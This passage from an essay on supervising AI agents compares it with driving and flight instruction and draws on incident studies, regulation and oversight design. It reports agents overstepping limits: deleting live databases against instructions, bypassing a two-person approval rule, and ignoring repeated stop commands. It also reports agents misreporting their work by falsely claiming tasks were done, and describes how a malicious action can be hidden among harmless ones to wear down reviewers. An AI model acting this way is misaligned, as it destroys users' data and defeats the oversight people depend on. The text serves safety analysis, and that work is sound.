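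Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the question of blame before any crash happens. It lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely without anyone monitoring them. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour and answer to the regulator. The car can prompt the person to take over, but it must give them enough time, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

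The Act would not have protected Vasquez or the Tesla driver, because both their cars needed constant monitoring. It gives strong protection to people in cars that don't need a supervisor, but does not extend it to people who must supervise a car, even an almost reliable one.

### When an AI agent deletes the database

AI agents have already caused similar disputes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database in July 2025. The founder had told the agent to make no changes, and found out only after the data was gone. Replit accepted much of the blame when its chief executive publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised safeguards, including keeping test databases separate from live ones.

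Amazon, by contrast, blamed a 2025 outage on user error, specifically badly configured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. According to Wang and colleagues, its coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug but had inherited an engineer's extensive access rights. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

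Amazon's explanation has some merit, because an agent without those rights couldn't have caused the outage. But an employer also decides how its access controls work. If one engineer's settings were enough to let an agent skip a two-person check, the company had a weak safeguard as well as a careless user. Amazon was both the engineer's employer and the agent's vendor, so blaming the settings protected its product.

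The public might be more forgiving of users than Amazon was. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which one party asks another to make money, and the second independently decides to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the hacker, whether it was a human or an AI. A user who gives an agent a reasonable task and doesn't choose the harmful method may therefore get some sympathy. But if the agent destroys a database, the database is still lost, and the agent can't pay to replace it.

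Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, as well as on the underlying model. Some of the incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, like the customers in China. The incidents come from public databases, which over-represent newsworthy failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often vendors or users get the blame.

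### Time, information and authority

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 or later.

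An agent that writes ordinary business software would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have helped the founder who lost the database. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do, but say little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. In their view, the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means. Article 14 does at least require providers to design for oversight, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when a capable overseer with a working stop button still misses the error.

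It seems unfair to blame supervisors for an error they never had the time, information and authority to prevent. It is harder to judge people who had all three and then lost them. Vasquez had them until she looked down. The Replit user had forbidden changes but had no chance to stop the deletion. The Amazon engineer may have been unable to stop Kiro once it was running, but someone could have restricted its access beforehand. A user may make the most blameworthy decision before the task begins, by giving an agent a password it doesn't need, much as the Barbados instructor did by lending out his van.

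Holding supervisors responsible is reasonable even when the company is also at fault. Vasquez accepted a paid job that consisted largely of watching, and other road users depended on her doing it. The threat of blame can persuade people to put their phones away, though it can't stop their minds from wandering. Without that threat, some might deliberately leave the machine's errors uncorrected. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers could learn not to correct an automated car's mistakes so that the car would be blamed for a crash.

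But putting most of the blame on supervisors weakens the company's reasons to help them. Suppose a second safety driver costs $100,000 and would prevent an average of $250,000 in harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will hire one. If it expects to pay for only a third, the second driver saves it about $83,000, so it will save money by not hiring one. Likewise, if the vendor pays for everything an agent destroys, a user has little financial reason to spend an hour restricting the agent's access.

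Courts can reduce this problem by asking whether each party took reasonable precautions, instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. By that standard, Vasquez should have watched the road, and Uber should have checked that she was watching it. Her failure doesn't excuse Uber's, even though only she was convicted.

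## How supervising an AI agent differs

Which precautions are reasonable depends on what the supervisor can see, stop and undo. All three differ for someone overseeing an AI agent, who is sometimes in a better position than a flight instructor or driving examiner.

### Three days' work in one task

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of leading models in March 2025 at around 50 minutes, a little longer than a British driving test. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities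 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

These hours measure the amount of work, not how long a supervisor has to watch. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the calculation ignores how long the AI takes. If an agent finished 27 hours' worth of work in one hour, its supervisor would have far more to check than an examiner does, and little time to check it as it happened. Even someone who could review work ten times faster than they could do it would need 2.7 hours.

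The time horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be between about 12 and 62 hours, and even the low end is as long as 18 driving tests.

Longer tasks also make it harder to judge an agent from a sample of its work. Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to make a task-ruining error at any point. It would make such an error in less than 2 percent of work periods as long as a driving test, whereas British examiners physically intervene in one test in eight. Someone who checked only one such period would rarely see a task-ruining error, even though the agent would fail half of its 27-hour tasks. Real errors are probably less evenly spread,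 so this is only a rough guide.

### Nine seconds to delete a database

Cursor, a coding agent, deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent was using an access key issued for managing web addresses, but the key also allowed it to delete data. This is one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

The driving instructor behind the queue of cars had less than two seconds, but he was already looking at the road. A user who glanced at the screen once a minute would have had a 15 percent chance of looking during those nine seconds. They would then have had to understand the command and stop it before it did much damage.

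An approval prompt before the deletion would have given the user as much time as they wanted to decide. An agent's speed makes it much harder to supervise when it acts without asking, but an agent that pauses for approval can be easier to supervise than any pilot. The pause helps only if the user reads the prompt, and many of the testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command may not have read theirs.

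### How often people had no time to step in

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the news reports behind each one and kept the 695 in which a real agent had failed in its dealings with people. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not matched, and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all those that belonged.

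They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap, and two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person is involved in everything the agent contributes. At high autonomy, the agent takes the lead while the person delegates, approves or observes. Six of the 12 kinds bear directly on supervision:

| Kind of failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
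|---|---|---|---|
| User can't tell what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause or redirect it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Error is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

People had no timely chance to intervene in 22 percent of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1 percent of the low-autonomy ones. A gap in this direction is expected, since an agent working alone can finish before anyone looks.

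In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or hand over to a person. Of these, 25 were at low autonomy, where the most common problem was that the agent carried on, or got worse, after the user objected. Users of the chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they rejected them. In one high-autonomy incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

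We can't use these counts to estimate how often supervisors of AI agents run out of time, because the databases, like aviation accident files, leave out errors that someone stopped early. The databases also cover 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the difference between the two levels may partly reflect newer products or journalists' interests. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the differences.

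The collection also includes cases that don't involve the kind of AI agent discussed here. One of the six low-autonomy cases in which nobody had time to act was a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. The high-autonomy group includes both users who approve a plan beforehand and users who see only a summary afterwards.

### Undoing the damage, and sharing it

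A programmer can often undo an agent's changes by going back to the previous version, but a flight or driving instructor can't undo a crash. When changes can be undone, supervision is easier because intervening late may work as well as intervening early.

But some actions destroy what the user would need to undo them. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, and it deleted everything on a section of the disk. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Backups give a user room for error, as altitude does for a flight instructor, and both must be in place before the mistake. PocketOS had backups, but its agent could delete those too.

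A flight instructor who reacts too late may die with the student. A person overseeing an AI agent is usually in no physical danger, so they can think calmly, but they also have less reason to keep watching. The agent's mistakes may harm a stranger instead. In one incident, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

Someone supervising an AI agent doesn't share the danger, which probably makes supervision worse. It is hard to say by how much, because strong reasons to pay attention don't always prevent failures. The aircrews who missed submarines and the instructors who died in accidents had very strong reasons, and so did Vasquez, who was inside the car she was supposed to be watching.

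### Reading the plan and trusting the report

An agent can write out its plan before it starts and show each command before running it, whereas a driving instructor has to infer what a learner is about to do from her feet, her eyes and the movement of the car. This should make an agent easier to supervise, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, reasoning and exchanges between their components faster than people can properly review them.

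The agent may also depart from its plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 cases, in 4,367 posts, in which an agent hadn't carried out a task as the user expected, excluding those in which it was simply unable to do the task. In 763 of these failures (11.5 percent), the agent departed from the expected course, for example by ignoring a plan that the user had approved.

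In another 679 cases, or 10.3 percent, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unfinished after reporting that all were done. Human operators also give wrong accounts, as the helicopter pilot in Wyoming did when he said he had raised the nose. His instructor could look at the nose to check, but someone who returns to a finished task may have only the agent's report.

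False reports therefore make supervision harder, but the supervisor can often check them. An agent's software can log every command, while the light aircraft that crashed in Florida and Utah had no voice or video recorder. A careful reviewer may be able to work out what an agent did with more certainty than accident investigators usually can, though possibly too late to prevent harm.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the study's 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each failure was. The kinds they rated as more serious tended to get lower ratings for noticeability, with a rank correlation of −0.61. For example, participants considered bypassing a security control especially serious, and an agent that does this may leave no visible sign.

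The worst driving errors tend to be easier to see. An examiner is more likely to notice a candidate pulling out in front of a van than missing a mirror check. If the survey reflects what happens in practice, people overseeing AI agents can't count on serious failures being easy to notice. But the survey measured opinions about scenarios, not whether anyone noticed a real failure, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Some participants may also have considered a failure serious because it was hard to notice.

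Neither the Reddit posts nor the survey is a good guide to how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual experiences, and the language model missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many survey participants had experienced it. Survey participants, in turn, could report only the failures they noticed. Only 5 of 17 said they had seen an agent bypass a security control, but it could have happened to others without their knowledge.

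### Unfamiliar errors and several agents at once

An experienced instructor has seen most beginners' mistakes many times. He knows that a student in a weight-shift aircraft may push the bar the wrong way, so he can have his hands ready. Some errors by AI agents are familiar too, such as deleting the wrong folder, but others are strange. One Reddit user described an agent that got stuck in a loop, apologising 64 times and trying to stop itself 294 times.

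The larger problem is that an agent's success at one task may reveal less about its ability at another than a student's would. An instructor can reasonably assume that a student who lands well in a strong crosswind can also taxi. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI systems with unreliable abilities that nobody programmed or expected. A supervisor can't safely assume that such a system will manage an easy task just because it has managed a hard one.

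One agent can also make the same error for many people, whereas a student pilot's mistake usually affects one flight. An agent from Lovable, a website-building company, wrote a login check that blocked the people it should have let in and let in those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went into use with this flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. But once somebody has identified an agent's mistake, its other users know what to look for.

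People can probably learn some of this. In the survey, people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may help, or people may remember only the failures they noticed.

An instructor normally watches one student, but a user can run several agents at once, and each agent can start others. Mittal and colleagues found 42 complaints about agents passing work to helpers in ways the user hadn't authorised, such as starting unnecessary helpers or giving them too much access. If five agents each ask for permission once every two minutes, their user will face a prompt every 24 seconds on average and have five jobs to keep in mind. None of the studies described here measures how many more errors people miss with each extra agent. The effect could be large, judging by the airline pilots who missed more than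 half of their callouts when busy with something else.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents. To judge whether an agent has done a task well, a person needs to understand the task and think critically about it. In their view, using agents gradually weakens both abilities.

They add, more speculatively, that if developers train agents using signs of users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds convincing, training could favour agents that are persuasive over agents that are right. Such agents would be still harder to supervise.

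This position paper includes no original experiment. It draws on older research about automation, newer studies of chatbots, and accounts from people who use coding agents. Some of these studies found that people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Another found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which the paper describes as initial evidence.

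This evidence supports the claim that people often think less carefully when an AI system is helping them, but it is weaker evidence that months of overseeing agents make someone lastingly worse at catching errors. To show a lasting decline, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly and compare them with others who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities decline in practice.

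In the experiment with silent coding errors, more skilled programmers fixed more of them, which supports the idea that supervisors need to understand the task. But there was no sign that using agents had eroded or improved participants' ability.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first point seems stronger, because a user who misjudges a web page can usually reconsider before acting on it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and need good judgement to spot a wrong one.

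Flight instructors are better protected against losing their skills than programmers who oversee coding agents. Instructors have periodic reviews, and they practise whenever they demonstrate a manoeuvre or take the controls. A programmer overseeing an agent may go months without writing any code, and usually no regulator will ask for proof that they still can.

Recent practice probably helps, as the Wyoming pilot's accident after three months away suggests, but the Utah instructor's earlier spin recovery shows practice doesn't guarantee a rescue.

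### What should carry over from cockpit and car

Findings about the limits of human attention should carry over best to AI agents, because they depend more on the supervisor than on who or what is being supervised. People miss rare errors, check reliable operators less, and supervise worse when they have something else to do. The decline in attention during the first half-hour is less certain to carry over, because Mackworth's observers watched continuously, while someone answering an agent's prompts does not.

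The way instructors decide when to step in should also work for agents, although the tradeoffs differ. Interrupting a student reduces their practice and confidence, whereas interrupting an agent mostly takes time, so a user has less reason to let an agent get partway into a mistake. But the time adds up. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to check, its user will spend 33 minutes a day on approvals.

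A flight instructor can usually tell that time to step in is running out because the ground is getting closer. An AI agent's mistakes may stay easy to reverse for hours, until it deletes the only copy of a file or sends a payment. Unless the user knows which step can't be reversed, copying the instructor's habit of watching a little longer could be a bad idea.

Estimates of how likely the operator is to make an error carry over least well to AI agents. Instructors base theirs on how the student and many similar students have performed. An agent's record is less useful for tasks unlike those it has already done, and an update to the underlying model may make the record out of date.

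Most of what instructors know about physically taking control won't apply, because nobody has to overpower an AI agent physically. But the owner of the disappearing emails had much the same problem as an instructor whose student has frozen on the controls. Pilots confirm aloud who is flying because a pilot who asks for control may not yet have it. A user who tells an agent to stop also needs to know that it has stopped.

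## Designing human supervision of AI agents

Someone who designs supervision for an AI agent can decide when the agent stops to ask a person, what it shows that person, and how long its mistakes stay reversible. Most of these decisions are about how to use the person's limited attention.

### Asking about plans or single commands

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to run single commands, which suggests that they look at plans more closely. Users see a plan before they get into the habit of clicking "approve", and it describes the work in terms they care about, such as which customers will get a refund. A single command may make sense only to someone who remembers the commands before it.

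The figures don't prove this, because rejection rates depend on how often something is wrong as well as on how carefully people look. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands needed changing, users who read everything perfectly would still reject them at these rates. Users may also reject a plan only because they have thought of something to add. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a command for others, and counting how many in each group catch it.

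Asking about plans is still sensible, since one correction to a plan can prevent the same error in a hundred commands. The main objection is that the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experienced developers often treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, but some of the Reddit users described earlier found that their agents had ignored approved plans. Software can help compare the agent's actions with the plan. If the plan mentions three database tables and the agent tries to change a fourth, the system can stop it and ask.

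### Checkpoints in a long task

Even a good plan can go wrong at the second step, and the user may not find out until the end. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only the finished result. When the result was wrong, they typically looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

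The researchers turned this pattern into a model that picks the checkpoints that minimize expected total time. Its inputs are the time needed to run a check, to inspect one past step, and for the agent to redo a step, along with each step's probability of success. The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards, comparing every possible next checkpoint from each position.

Suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after every fourth step, the agent must redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 11, the agent must redo two steps either way, and the checks after steps 4 and 8 save no time.

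A simplified version of the calculation shows how often to check. Let *q* be the chance of an error in each step, *c* the time for one check, and *r* the time to inspect and redo one step. Checking every *n* steps costs *c*/*n* per step. Each error wastes about half the interval, or *nr*/2, so errors cost about *qnr*/2 per step. The total is lowest when

*n* = √(2*c*/(*qr*)).

If *c* and *r* are both 10 seconds and the agent gets 8 percent of steps wrong, the user should check every 5 steps. If it gets 0.08 percent wrong, the user should check every 50. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors therefore needs a tenth as many checks.

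Zhou and colleagues tested their full model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred them. They shortened tasks with an early error by about 29 percent, but tasks with an error in the middle by only about 2 percent. They made tasks with a late error 4.5 percent longer, as the 12-step example would suggest.

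These savings probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The timed comparison seems to include only tasks with an error, since each participant's one error-free task was additional. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra checks would only take up time in those runs. The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule works better than evenly spaced checks.

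A more serious objection is that the model measures only time. A wrong payment can do more harm than a bad photo edit, even if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, which seems right. The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but participants in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

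### How many requests a person can handle

Checks take effort and reviewers tire, so a system that requests approval for every action may not be the safest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each further request then lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

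Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and spread evenly through the session, and the reviewer can check 25 requests before starting to tire. If the system asks about every action, the reviewer is reliable for the first 25 requests, declines over the next 40, and catches only one dangerous action in five after that, for an average catch rate of about 56 percent. If an automated filter instead passes on 30 actions, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, the reviewer has hardly begun to tire by the end and catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions the filter passes on.

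| Per 100 actions | Ask about everything | Ask about 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | 10 | 9 |
| Dangerous actions the reviewer catches | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The capacity and the rate of decline are assumptions taken from Turan's model, and the number of dangerous actions and the quality of the filter are invented. The filter matters most. If it found only half of the dangerous actions, the reviewer would catch fewer than five, and asking the reviewer about every action would be safer.

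Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64 percent of the actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57 percent through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72 percent. The filter performed poorly on these difficult cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary work.

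In the model, an attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system referred 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it referred only 26 percent, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100.

Turan says that the fatigue is simulated and would need to be measured in real reviewers. Evidence on real people suggests that the model overestimates how many dangerous actions reviewers catch at the start, since Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would catch one or two of the 10 dangerous actions under either policy. But the model also leaves out a likely benefit of asking for approval less often. People miss targets more often when they are rare,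 and the filter raises the share of dangerous actions among the requests from 10 percent to 30 percent.

Any filter also needs a definition of "dangerous", and people may not share one. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three people reviewed a coding agent's run of 56 actions and marked when someone should interrupt it. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists. Their agreement score was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A later correction to the paper doesn't affect these ratings. One run is very little evidence, but it suggests that designers should give reviewers concrete rules, such as "ask before deleting anything without a backup", instead of asking them to judge what looks risky.

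### Letting software check first

Since people are poor at reading a stream of requests, a second AI system can read them instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check examines each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's working environment. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

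Anthropic gives an example from its own offices. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar system in Cursor. Most actions are handled by lists of permitted commands and a sandbox, which limits what a command can affect. An automated reviewer checks the rest. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats involve at least one interruption. These figures suggest that the system rarely interrupts users, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses.

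Anthropic published an analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

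This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, and will look worse even if manual approval is just as safe.

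The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't report the real flagging rates or how often people agreed with the model's grades, and it was using the comparison to promote its own product.

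Outside testing gives a better idea of what the check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the check in response, and its miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The second round included attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the check to known attacks. Another company hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, but its test shows little about what the check adds. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, and almost none succeeded against the latest models without auto mode.

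The weakness of returning to manual approval is that it gives control to a user who may not have been following the work, just when the agent has been trying one blocked action after another. An automated car that hands over in an emergency creates the same problem, but an agent can wait while the user finds out what happened. A designer could help by showing the blocked actions and the agent's reasons for trying them, since the earlier blocks will be of little use as a warning if the user sees only the next command.

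### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

An automated check leaves people with fewer requests to review, and a person who sees few errors may stop expecting any. Mitchell and colleagues list several possible remedies, most of them taken from other fields, but report no trial of them on people supervising AI agents.

One remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions and the designer plants 10 more, reviewers will encounter errors 11 times as often. Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, and both feedback and frequent signals helped observers in the laboratory. Anthropic's test with a fake dangerous command shows that planting errors can measure people's performance, but does not show whether the method improves it.

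The measurement needs many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches all 20 could still be missing up to about one in seven errors, at the 95 percent confidence level. The planted errors must also be harmless if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better. Employers could reduce the first risk by using a missed error only to trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

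Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with an agent and working without one. There is better evidence for breaks, which helped Mackworth's observers, though nobody knows how well that result applies to reading an agent's requests. A new reviewer has to understand what the agent has done so far, so reviewers should change at a natural stopping point in the work, with written notes.

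Reviewers might stay more attentive if they had something active to do, such as writing down what they expect the agent to do before they see its plan. The airline pilots' minds wandered less when they were flying than when they were monitoring. But they missed more altitude calls when other duties kept them busy, so the extra task should be about the work under review. Users may also resist such tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

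Practice without the agent is meant to preserve the skill that a reviewer needs to recognise bad work. Britain requires something similar of delegated examiners, who work for bus and lorry companies, police forces and fire services and are permitted to test their colleagues. The government's guidance, *Employ delegated driving examiners to provide driving tests*, requires them to conduct 40 tests a year and to spend at least four days every two years on their examining skills and five days every five years on their own driving. An examiner who has conducted no tests for six months may not test again until DVSA confirms in writing that they can.

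A company could adopt the same rule for people who approve an agent's database changes. They would make some changes themselves every month, and anyone who had made none for six months would stop approving the agent's. The drawback is that this takes staff time, which the company bought the agent to save. A few hours a month seems reasonable when nobody else could spot a bad change, but no study described here shows how much practice is enough.

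### Limits, reversible actions and stopping

A fixed limit on what an agent can do is the equivalent of a flight instructor's minimum altitude. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company that Vorwerck describes, engineers prohibit the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. An engineer at another company, Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails and messages to other people.

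People remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic found that about half of those who use Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. In 43 percent of cases, the rule allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but users can restore them by switching to another mode.

The database or cloud service should therefore enforce the most important limits itself. If the agent's account has no permission to delete data, a user who is impatient or persuaded by the agent can't approve a deletion by mistake. The account also mustn't be able to give itself more permissions. In another example from Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

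Making actions reversible gives the supervisor more time. If PocketOS's database had marked the records as deleted and kept them for seven days, the recovery margin would have been seven days instead of nine seconds. Storage costs money, and privacy law or a customer's request may require a company to erase some data sooner. But most companies can afford to delay most deletions by a week.

A stop command should work like a driving instructor's brake, which doesn't need the learner's cooperation. A typed "stop" is closer to a spoken instruction, because the agent has to read it and comply. The Meta director whose agent kept deleting her email needed a control on her phone that would end the program or cut off its access. The system should also confirm that nothing is still running, including helper agents.

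Stopping halfway can also do harm, as when the student tried to abandon a takeoff with too little runway left. An agent stopped while moving money between accounts may have taken it out of one without adding it to the other. Database transactions prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent works in transactions, the supervisor can stop it at any moment and the database will undo the unfinished group. The database can't undo emails or bank payments that have already gone out, so a person should approve those beforehand.

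### Separating teacher from examiner

British delegated examiners may train some of their employer's drivers and test others, but they can't train and test the same person. A trainer who tests her own pupil is partly marking her own teaching. If she never noticed that he checks his mirrors too late, she probably won't notice it during the test either.

The examiner and candidate may still work for the same company, which has reasons to want the candidate to pass. DVSA therefore checks the examiners. Its staff must be able to visit every year and can sit in on tests for at least half a day a year, and every test vehicle needs a seat for them. Employers keep test records for two years, and DVSA can withdraw its approval.

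Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that a person who benefits when an AI agent's work is approved not oversee that agent. A developer with a deadline has a reason to accept code that seems to work. The usual objection is that an outsider knows less about the task, but sharing the developer's notes and the agent's log would help, and the developer can still check the work first.

AI companies face a larger version of this problem when they judge the safety of their own models. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR staff publish.

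Anthropic can remove confidential details, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

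OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, another assessor, Transluce, described a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

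*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the "employee-level access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than that promise.

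Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see problems that a final test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. An evaluator who sees only the finished model is like a driving examiner with 40 minutes to judge a stranger. An evaluator who stays for months learns more, as an instructor does, but may also grow closer to the people they assess.

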